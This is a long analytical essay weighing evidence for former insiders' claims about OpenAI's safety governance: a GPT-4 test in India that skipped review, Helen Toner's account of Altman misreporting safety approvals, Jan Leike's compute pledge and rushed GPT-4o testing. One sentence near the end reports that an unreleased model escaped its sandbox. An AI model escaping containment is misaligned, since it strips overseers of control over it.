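The commitment can be identified, but its full terms are not known. Both companies had agreed to review powerful models before their first release or deployment, but it is hard to say whether a limited test counts as either. Microsoft could argue that it does not. Its 2023 paper lists an "incremental release strategy" among the ways it managed Bing's risks, and companies normally try products on a small group to find faults before a wider launch. But Madhyamam describes the people in India as real users who did not know they were dealing with GPT-4. A duty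 to review a model before its first release would achieve little if a company could try the model on the public first.

The claim includes a product, a country and a year, which is far more detail than most former employees have given, but it doesn't include a start date or the number of users. The forum posts suggest that the tests were under way by November, but Microsoft had been trying out chatbots in India since 2020, so it is not certain that the people who complained were talking to GPT-4.

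Kokotajlo and Campbell both seem to have learned of the missed review at OpenAI, possibly from the same colleagues, and neither is known to have witnessed it. Jacob Hilton, who signed the "Right to Warn" letter with Kokotajlo, told The New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", but he too may have been relying on what people at OpenAI were saying.

Proof that the India tests ran on another model would have shown the claim false. Shaw asserted that they did, but Microsoft later dropped that assertion. A record of the board's approval from before the tests began would also show the claim false, and either company could look for one today.

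### Harm, intent and blame

Although the review was missed, there is no public evidence that the tests seriously hurt anyone. The known complaints from the period are about a chatbot that was rude or strange, and even Campbell thought the model posed little risk.

It is less clear whether Microsoft skipped the review on purpose. The Bing team may not have known about the rule, or may have thought that a small test was exempt. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If that is right, Microsoft can hardly have overlooked the issue altogether, but it may have believed the decision was its own to make. OpenAI's reported warning about the Bing launch in early 2023 was separate. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cautioned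 Microsoft about the risks of launching a Bing chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4.

The evidence that Microsoft broke the procedure is stronger than the evidence against OpenAI, because Microsoft ran Bing and chose to start the tests. Kokotajlo's criticism of OpenAI rests mainly on his claim that the joint board heard about the tests and let the wider release go ahead. This is the fourth part of his account, and it has the least support. If Shaw was right that a joint body reviewed and approved the 2023 release, the board may have considered the complaints from India and decided that Microsoft had dealt with them.

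It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI advised against it and that nobody disclosed the deployment to OpenAI's leadership at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders knew of the plan but not that Microsoft had gone ahead with it. A separate question is what OpenAI's directors were told, and when. The most useful evidence on OpenAI's share of the blame would be the safety board's records from the weeks after the complaints arrived, showing who attended its meetings, what they knew about India and whether anyone proposed stopping the release.

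## Helen Toner's account of what OpenAI's board was told about safety

Helen Toner, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, said six months later that he had repeatedly given OpenAI's board wrong information about the company's safety procedures. She gave no details at first, but a newspaper investigation and depositions in Musk's lawsuit have since provided several. The evidence that he did so once is stronger than the evidence that he did so on "multiple occasions", as she claimed.

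### What Toner said in May 2024

In an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show, in the episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, Toner said that Sam Altman had on multiple occasions given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had in place. She said this made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

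Toner said Altman gave the board "inaccurate" information about safety processes, a milder charge than the "outright lying" she accused him of elsewhere in the interview. A chief executive might give a board inaccurate information because he is lying, misinformed by his staff, or careless about the difference between "approved" and "nearly approved". Her claim could therefore be true even if Altman believed everything he told the board.

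She gave three other examples in the same answer:

- The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies.
- He lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that, as Fortune (2024) put it, cast Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's.

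These complaints are about candour, not about any safety process. The ChatGPT example attracted a lot of attention, and Altman more or less conceded it. He replied that OpenAI had thought of the launch as low-key research and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for about eight months. Shivon Zilis, another former director, later testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but her testimony hardly matters because Altman accepts the basic fact. The example is little evidence about safety either way, because a board can be uninformed about a launch that staff tested thoroughly.

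*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a post published soon after the broadcast, graded her statements one at a time. It concluded that her claim about safety processes "could be a big deal" but that she gave no details and no evidence beyond testimony. That was fair at the time, because Toner had not named a process, a date or anything Altman had said.

### What a director can and cannot observe

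Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 but was never on the company's safety staff. A director learns about a company from what executives say in meetings, documents they send or she requests, and employees who approach her privately. The Mendocino Voice reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers but does not manage the organisation.

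Toner could not have known first-hand whether OpenAI had tested a model properly. But she could know what Altman told the board, because she was on it, and she is a better witness to that than any safety researcher at the company. To know that what he said was wrong, she needed other evidence, such as a record of the decision or a conversation with someone who took part in it.

TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) reports that Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley were frustrated that they lacked the technical depth to judge how risky OpenAI's models were. The board spent a year deadlocked over which AI safety expert to add. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to the deadlock and generally proposed candidates with a commercial startup background. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Ilya Sutskever, who had served on the board with them, how familiar the two women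 had been with the company's operations. He said they seemed to have some familiarity but that he found it hard to assess.

This weakness is much less serious than it would be if Toner had claimed that OpenAI's tests were badly designed. Anyone can check the statement "the safety board approved this" against the safety board's records.

### Three enhancements to GPT-4

The first concrete example appeared in March 2025, when Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published an account of Altman's firing, taken from a forthcoming book. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12*, a blog post about Hagey's article, Altman claimed that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary, says that Altman told the board this in winter 2022, and quotes a description of the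 enhancements as "somewhat controversial". TBPN Digest adds that Toner discovered the discrepancy when she asked for documentation.

All three summaries draw on Hagey's work, so they count as one source. Hagey's own sources are harder to identify. Mowshowitz, who had long thought that Altman deserved to be fired, presumes that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was an important source. But Toner is the person best placed to describe what she found in the documentation. If the story came from her, even indirectly, Hagey's article made her claim more specific without corroborating it.

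The added detail is still valuable because it identifies a particular statement, its audience and an approximate date. OpenAI or Microsoft could disprove Toner's account by showing that the safety board had approved the other two enhancements before Altman spoke. Neither company appears to have done so, although OpenAI has had a strong motive to discredit her account.

The summaries do not describe the enhancements or include whether the safety board had rejected the other two or hadn't decided yet. Altman's statement would be much harder to excuse if the safety board had rejected them than if it was about to approve them, in which case he may only have been premature. The summaries also don't mention OpenAI releasing either one without approval, so the episode isn't evidence of an unreviewed launch.

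### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley also made their case in The Economist in May 2024, in an article about AI regulation and events at OpenAI. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the firing, replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims. They relied mainly on an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which they said had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They added that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

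Taylor and Summers may well have described their own experience accurately, but it began after the events in question. Altman also had an obvious reason to be careful with the new board, because the previous one had dismissed him for a lack of candour. Their only detailed rebuttal was about ChatGPT, and it made the same point about GPT-3.5 that Altman had made. They did not say whether he had given the old board correct information about safety approvals.

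Taylor had made a similar argument in a statement to the podcast. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quotes him as saying he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues" and that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Those employees acted out of confidence in Altman or fear of losing the company, and few of them could have known what Altman had told the directors about GPT-4.

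Altman responded in an interview on 29 May that he would "respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events". He did not specify which of her recollections he disputed, but he accepted the one about ChatGPT.

### What the WilmerHale review found and what OpenAI withheld

A special committee of the new board, chaired by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the report private. Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist that the company had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* replied that companies rarely publish internal investigations and that a summary of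 this length seemed typical. OpenAI may have followed normal practice, but readers still cannot check what the lawyers learned about the safety approvals.

The summary makes four findings that bear on Toner's claim:

1. The old board did not act "out of concerns regarding product safety or security". Nor was it reacting to how fast OpenAI was developing its models, to the state of its finances or to what it had told outsiders such as investors and customers.
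2. The firing resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman.
3. The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons. In that statement the directors had said that Altman was "not consistently candid" with them.
4. Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", although the board had the discretion to remove him.

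Taylor cited the first finding against Toner, but WilmerHale was explaining why the directors acted, while Toner was describing what Altman had told them. The finding and her claim can both be true, because a director who discovers that the chief executive has misreported a safety approval may lose trust in him without believing that the product is dangerous.

Toner had already said much the same as WilmerHale. In an interview published on 7 December 2023, the day before the committee hired the firm, she told The Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). It is therefore hard to see how WilmerHale's finding could refute her.

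However, the summary does not support her account. The third finding establishes that the directors were sincere in giving a lack of candour as their reason, but not that they were right about Altman. The fourth finding is also compatible with several versions of events, since a lawyer could conclude that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal whether he had misled the board once, often or never.

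WilmerHale says it evaluated the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board. It very probably looked at the GPT-4 approvals, and its full report may show who was right. The directors who kept Altman on presumably knew what the report contained, so their decision is some evidence that the lawyers found nothing the new board considered disqualifying. That evidence is weak, because nearly the whole staff had just threatened to leave, and the board might have tolerated a lot as a result.

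McCauley questioned whether Taylor could be impartial. In her deposition, she said Altman had earlier proposed him as a director. As she recalled it, Taylor himself had raised a concern about conflicts because he had known Altman for a very long time. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, but he said he was too removed from the process to judge the integrity of the firm's investigation.

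### The sworn evidence

#### McCauley and Toner

The court unsealed parts of the 2025 depositions in January 2026. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, published an exchange in which one of the lawyers took McCauley through six incidents that led the board to fire Altman. Three of them concerned safety reviews:

- Altman's statement that the safety board had approved all three enhancements to GPT-4
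- his failure to tell the directors about the GPT-4 test in India
- his statement that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review

McCauley agreed that each had been a factor. Her sworn testimony supports the story about the enhancements, which gives it a second director's backing, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The lawyer supplied the description, and she answered, "Yes, that was a factor." The question called Altman's words a "representation" and did not ask how she knew they were false. She must have believed they were false, or they would not have counted against him, but she may have learned it from Toner.

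Her answers also affect how the first WilmerHale finding should be read. Half of the incidents on the list involved safety reviews, so safety was part of the directors' thinking. The finding is accurate only if "concerns regarding product safety" means fear that a product was dangerous and excludes anger at being misinformed about how the company checked it. That is a reasonable reading, but readers of the summary alone would probably not guess that safety reviews had come up.

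At the trial in May 2026, the jury saw parts of McCauley's video deposition. The Mendocino Voice quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." According to a news report reposted by SarkariForms, she linked the statement about GPT-4 Turbo to a launch in India, but the report seems to merge two incidents that she described separately in her deposition.

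Toner's testimony, also by video, was broader. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, report that she said there was "no one single cause" for the firing and that the directors had seen a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial live, noted that Toner described the safety board's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. That remark suggests she had followed the board's work long enough to see it change. It is also mildly favourable to OpenAI, and a witness trying to damage the company could have left it out.

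#### Murati

Murati addressed the disputed statement about GPT-4 Turbo in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to a report from The Verge carried by Techyes (2026). After speaking with Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. In Hagey's account, as Mowshowitz relates it, the company's top lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him.

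Murati also testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She had been asking him to lead with clarity and not to undermine her. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying she was worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She had wanted him to remain chief executive, and in 2023 she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully.

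So Murati should not be counted as a safety whistleblower, and she did not testify that OpenAI had released a dangerous model. But her motive for complaining has little bearing on whether Altman said what she remembers. If anything, her evidence is more credible because she was not trying to prove a point about safety and did not want him removed. However, she has since co-founded a competitor to OpenAI.

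The larger problem is that Altman made this statement to Murati, not to the board, so it is not an instance of what Toner alleged. It does show that he gave a senior colleague false information about a safety process, which makes it easier to believe that he did the same to the directors.

#### Sutskever

Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors before Altman's firing. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he titled one section "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the Deployment Safety Board). Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he wrote the memo.

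Sutskever, though, had almost no first-hand knowledge of this incident. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he says that every screenshot in the section came from Murati and that he never spoke to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he answered, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it." He had believed that he knew because of what Murati had told him. He said that no new facts had changed his view, but that he had learned that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

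The directors seem to have done little of that investigating. Sutskever's memo suggested several people they might talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed up. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. This weakens the parts of the case that rested on Murati's screenshots. It matters less for the story about the three enhancements, because Toner is supposed to have checked that story against the documents months before anyone proposed firing Altman.

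Sutskever had interests both in criticizing Altman and in protecting OpenAI. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, and he now runs a rival company. But he still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

#### Altman

Altman testified on 12 May that he did not agree with the testimony depicting him as dishonest and that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers confronted him with what Murati, Sutskever and Toner had said. Both that article and Ortutay and O'Brien's describe a general denial, and neither reports him explaining the GPT-4 approvals or what he told Murati. A denial on oath carries some weight, but this one is vaguer than the accusations and so broad that it would be hard to show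 false.

### Which witnesses are independent

The five people who gave evidence are not five independent sources. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports Toner's testimony that Murati and Sutskever had supplied the documentation behind the board's decision, and much of what Sutskever supplied had come from Murati. McCauley said of the GPT-4 Turbo incident that "we saw screenshots to that effect", and these were almost certainly from that documentation. Murati is therefore the only first-hand witness to what Altman told her about the incident, and Sutskever and McCauley are repeating her evidence.

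Toner and McCauley could each have heard Altman's statement about the three enhancements, which would make them separate witnesses to what he said. However, they are allies who lost their board seats in the same dispute and wrote about it together. Toner is the only person known to have checked the statement against the records.

| Incident | Who received the information | Who knows first-hand | Does it fit Toner's claim? |
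|---|---|---|---|
| Altman said that all three GPT-4 enhancements had approval (winter 2022) | The board | Toner, who asked for the documentation | Yes |
| Altman did not mention the GPT-4 test in India (2022) | The board, which he did not tell | The directors | Partly, since silence is not inaccurate information |
| Altman said that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip review (2023) | Murati | Murati, who checked with Kwon | No, because he was not speaking to the board |

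Toner's and Murati's accounts are largely independent. The two held different positions, describe different statements about different models, and disagreed about whether Altman should go. The best reason to believe that Toner's example was more than a misunderstanding is that both of them caught him misreporting someone else's decision about a safety review. This support is limited, because the directors had seen Murati's material before Toner spoke in public, and it may have coloured Toner's memory of the earlier episode.

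Two other people could say more. Adam D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and then stayed on the board with the directors who backed him, so neither side could easily dismiss his recollection of what Altman said about the enhancements. Kwon could say whether he cleared GPT-4 Turbo. He has remained a senior executive under Altman, so sworn testimony from him that contradicted Altman would be very hard to explain away.

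### Grading the claim

Toner's original statement was too vague to test, and she added the necessary detail only ten months later. Altman probably did tell the board at least once that a safety approval existed when it did not. A director who heard him says so, another has sworn that the statement was among the reasons for firing him, and OpenAI has not produced the two missing approvals. The claim sits at about the second rung on the ladder of corroboration. It would rise to the fourth if the safety board's records became public and matched Toner's account, but they can't yet count as documentary evidence because only one side has described them.

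The evidence that this happened "on multiple occasions" is weaker. Only the story about the enhancements clearly fits her description. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the India test, so they didn't know a review had been missed, but that was an omission, and Toner complained of inaccurate information. She said there were examples she could not share. They may well exist, but they can't count as evidence until someone describes them.

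There is even less evidence that Altman meant to deceive the board. Murati's testimony makes an innocent mistake less likely, but she was describing a different conversation, about a different model, roughly a year later. Toner herself said he could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single case. He may have been practised at dishonesty, or some of the explanations may have been true.

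Even if the claim were fully proven, it would not show that OpenAI broke a published safety commitment. The company had no Preparedness Framework until the month after the firing, and Toner does not cite any other written promise. Altman did owe the directors accurate information, and Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board should not accept less from its chief executive. Schizer was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove their facts, and they were paying him $1,500 an hour, but few people would disagree with him on that point. Toner described harm to the board's oversight. The board could dismiss the chief executive over safety, but it could not use that power sensibly if it had to ask for the paperwork every time he said that a review was complete.

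## Jan Leike and the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team at the centre of that research, resigned the following May and wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power, or "compute". Unlike the complaints about India and about what Altman told the board, his complaint is about a public promise with a specific figure. But the wording around that figure makes it hard to show that OpenAI broke the promise.

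### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post that announced the Superalignment team and invited researchers to apply to join it. The company said it would put "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" towards aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

The words "to date" fix the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so the promise does not grow when the company buys more chips. Many people understood the promise to be larger. The project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, according to a South China Morning Post headline that mentioned no date. Leike also left out the date when he wrote at the launch that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent'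 AI* (2023) quoted.

"Secured" is less clear. It could mean only the chips OpenAI was already using, or also include capacity it had contracted for but not yet received, which would make the promised fifth larger.

OpenAI also promised the compute for work on the alignment problem, rather than to the Superalignment team itself. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment. It could therefore count other teams' alignment work towards the 20%, although most later accounts treat the whole amount as Superalignment's.

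The post lists Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, as its authors. They had more reason than anyone to want a precise definition, but the post doesn't include one. They may have trusted their colleagues, or this may have been the best wording they could get.

### An example with round numbers

Nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, according to a source quoted in Kahn's (2024) Fortune article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The source said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

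These readings would commit a company to very different amounts of computing power. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips when it makes the pledge, and its supply doubles every year. The table shows how many chips it would have to provide under each reading, with their share of the company's chips that year in brackets.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's chips | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
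| 20% every year | 200 (20%) | 200 (10%) | 200 (5%) | 200 (2.5%) |
| 5% every year | 50 (5%) | 50 (2.5%) | 50 (1.3%) | 50 (0.6%) |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 10 (1%) | 10 (0.5%) | 10 (0.3%) | 170 (2.1%) |

The most generous reading of the promise provides four times as much computing power as either of the others. Even on that reading, the promised chips fall from a fifth of the company's supply to a fortieth by the fourth year.

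Suppose that in the eighth month the team has 10 chips and asks for 40 more to run an experiment, and executives refuse. The company is already 190 chips behind if it promised 20% every year, but it is on schedule if it promised the bulk in the fourth year. In that case it can keep refusing for more than two years. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so on the second reading its pledge is not yet due.

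Putting off most of the compute fits the research plan in the blog post, though it sounds like a technicality because OpenAI said it wanted to solve the problem within the same four years. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level and only then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. A company following that plan in good faith might well have used little compute at first.

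### What Leike wrote when he left

Leike published his posts on X on 17 May 2024, in the same week that OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company.

One of his statements is factual. He wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Leike co-led the team, so he almost certainly knew whether it was short of compute. Budgets and logs of requests could disprove the statement. But he wrote only "sometimes", gave no figures and did not mention the 20%, so he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge, although people often cite him as if he had.

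Leike's best-known line, quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". No budget could prove or refute this judgement, because it depends on how much priority safety ought to have and on what counts as safety work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike with a joint post that put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theoretical ways of making later ones safe. Someone who shares their view might see the end of Superalignment as a change of method. Others, including the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, doubt that the long-term risks deserve so much attention.

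In an earlier reply, Altman had written, "he's right we have a lot more to do", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the superalignment team to help keep superintelligent AI safe*. This concession is too general to count as an admission about compute. In the passages the press quoted, neither Altman nor Brockman denied that the team had been short of compute.

### The refused requests

The accusation that OpenAI broke the pledge came four days after Leike's posts, in Kahn's article. He cited half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work, who said the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023.

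The sources said teams could get chips in two ways. OpenAI budgeted a regular allocation for each team, which it reassessed every quarter, and Superalignment's share was far below the promised level. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but the sources said leaders routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. They said Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

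The account is specific about procedures and names, which makes it easier to refute than most anonymous claims. It does not give the size of any request, the date of any refusal, the number of chips the team had or a comparison with other teams. If OpenAI was short of chips, it may have been turning down everyone's flex requests, and the refusals would then be weak evidence of how it ranked safety. They would still matter in judging whether OpenAI kept its pledge, because it had promised this work a fixed amount regardless of what other teams needed.

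Kahn described his sources only as familiar with the team, so some may not have been members. Some feared losing their jobs, so they presumably still worked at OpenAI. Others feared losing vested equity under the exit agreements, which OpenAI had not yet withdrawn. These are good reasons for staying anonymous, but the anonymity prevents readers from judging whether a source had seen a budget or only heard complaints about one.

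The sources differed on the timing of the shortage. Five said it became worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever voted against him and lost his influence in the company. One said the team had been short of computing power from the start. This disagreement makes it less likely that the sources had coordinated their story. If the shortage did begin in the summer of 2023, it could not have been a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

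### The figures that emerged in 2026

In a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

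OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had in July 2023, while the four people's figure of about 1% to 2% was a share of the company's computing power as a whole, which was presumably growing. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly, as Tech Brew did when it summarized this as a pledge of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, of which the team got about 1% to 2%.

If the promise was 5% a year, a team with 1% to 2% of the total would have been on schedule only if OpenAI's supply had grown to between 2.5 and 5 times its July 2023 level. That is a lot of growth for ten months, though the lower end is not absurd. If the promise was 20% every year, the supply would have had to grow to between 10 and 20 times that level, which is very unlikely. So the figure is strong evidence that OpenAI fell short of the most natural reading of its pledge, and much weaker evidence that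 it fell short of the narrowest one. If the four people were counting chips, the old hardware strengthens the case against OpenAI, since an old chip does less work than a new one.

The New Yorker also reported that Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This may be the most damaging evidence, because OpenAI's best defence is that it still had time to deliver, and that defence fails if one of the executives who allocated the chips had already given up on delivering. But the quoted passage is a paraphrase of Murati's words and does not identify who reported them. An email from her would be much stronger evidence than a recollection by Leike, who was a party to the dispute.

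Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". People who stayed at OpenAI or joined it because of the promise had a real grievance if the company's leaders never expected to keep it, regardless of how much time the four-year deadline allowed.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 added little evidence about the compute promise. Sutskever testified that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026), but the press reports of his testimony don't include a figure for compute. Rosie Campbell told the jury about the end of the safety teams. The Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment, but OpenAI had done so more than six months earlier, which suggests that either she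 or the reporter mixed up two events. The lawyers had little reason to go through compute budgets, because the judge had warned them that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company had also paused some of its frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Monitoring today's models is different from the research that OpenAI described in 2023. OpenAI could argue that the monitoring counts towards its 20% pledge, which extended to putting new methods into deployment, but this would not change what the team received before May 2024.

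### Kokotajlo's count of the staff who left

In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo made a related claim in another Fortune article, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. That is a loss of 47%, or "nearly half".

This count came from one man, who did not publish a list or explain whom he had included. He had left OpenAI in April, so he must have relied partly on others for the later departures, and he still had friends working on AGI safety there. Goldman named eight people who had left besides Leike and Sutskever, so readers can check most of the 14 departures that the count implies.

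The starting figure of 30 is harder to check. Kahn reported that Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May, so if 30 is right, very few AGI safety staff worked elsewhere in the company. If the real total was 45 and the same 14 people left, the loss was 31%. The count also excludes anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime.

Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, but he acknowledged that he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI did not comment before the article appeared. A day later Goldman added a spokesperson's statement that repeated, almost word for word, the praise of its safety record OpenAI had given in June when asked about India. It did not address Kokotajlo's numbers, although OpenAI could have corrected them from its own staff records.

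By October, Obsolete was writing that Fortune had reported the loss of "more than half" of these employees, but the estimate came from a former employee, who had said "nearly half."

The 2023 pledge did not include a number of staff, so even an exact count of departures could not show that OpenAI had broken a commitment. The departures do make the complaint about compute more believable, since researchers who can't run their experiments have a good reason to leave. But people also leave because a rival offers them more money or because their manager has gone.

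### Who could check the pledge

OpenAI made the pledge five months before it published its first Preparedness Framework, and the pledge had no equivalent of the framework's review committee. In the blog post, OpenAI did not assign anyone to measure the 20%, set a date for reporting on it or explain how it would announce a change. Nobody at OpenAI had to declare when a shortfall in compute had become a breach, and a shortfall builds up gradually, whereas a release without the required tests would break the framework on a particular day.

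To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much all its teams have since used for aligning superintelligence. Leike knew how much compute his own team had, but he may not have known how much other teams used for this work. Only OpenAI has all the figures. It had a commercial reason to keep them secret in 2023, when competitors could have used them to estimate the size of its next model. That reason is much weaker now that the chips are several years old.

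### How much of the claim holds up

Leike's statement that his team struggled for compute is very likely true. He had first-hand knowledge, Kahn's sources supported him within days, and Altman and Brockman did not contradict him when they replied. The team also very likely received far less than a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. The evidence for this is at about the second rung of the ladder, because the people who described the shortage probably learned of it from the same budgets and the same refusals. The New Yorker's four sources may also be among Kahn's six, so they should not be counted as ten separate people.

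The claim that OpenAI broke its pledge is weaker, though still more likely true than not. It depends on reading the pledge to mean that the team should have started receiving a substantial part of the 20% in the first year. Leike's colleagues clearly read it that way, and OpenAI could have corrected them while it was using the figure to recruit. Murati's reported answer suggests that leaders had dropped the promise rather than postponed it.

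OpenAI could still keep the pledge as worded. A fifth of the compute it had in July 2023 is probably a small part of what it has now, and it has until July 2027 to spend that much on the problem. It may already have done so, if alignment work across the company counts. None of that compute would have reached the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded with more than three of the pledge's four years left.

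## Claims that OpenAI cut safety testing to days

Newspapers have twice reported that OpenAI shortened its safety testing to launch a model sooner. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests of GPT-4o into a single week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time had fallen from months to days. The compute pledge specified a percentage, but OpenAI had never promised to test a model for any particular length of time.

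### The week before GPT-4o's launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. According to the Post's article, which the Sun Journal republished, some members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. One source said, "We basically failed at the process."

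The Post had three sources for this, all anonymous because they feared retaliation. It described them only as familiar with the matter, so they could have been current or former employees, although the word "we" suggests that at least one was involved in the process. The article also quoted two former employees by name, but neither was describing that week. William Saunders, who had spoken on a podcast about "rushed and not very solid" safety work, resigned in February, about three months before the launch. Jan Leike was still at OpenAI in May, but he didn't mention the tests in his line about "shiny products".

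Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a second account in October in a Fortune article, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One of their sources said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. The source also said that the safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati for more time and that she told them the date could not move. OpenAI had picked 13 May because Google was due to present its own AI products the next day.

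Fortune's reporters interviewed current and former employees, who may include the Post's three sources, so the article may not add new witnesses. The difference between a week and nine days is too small to matter, since the sources may have counted from different starting points.

### What OpenAI had to do before the launch

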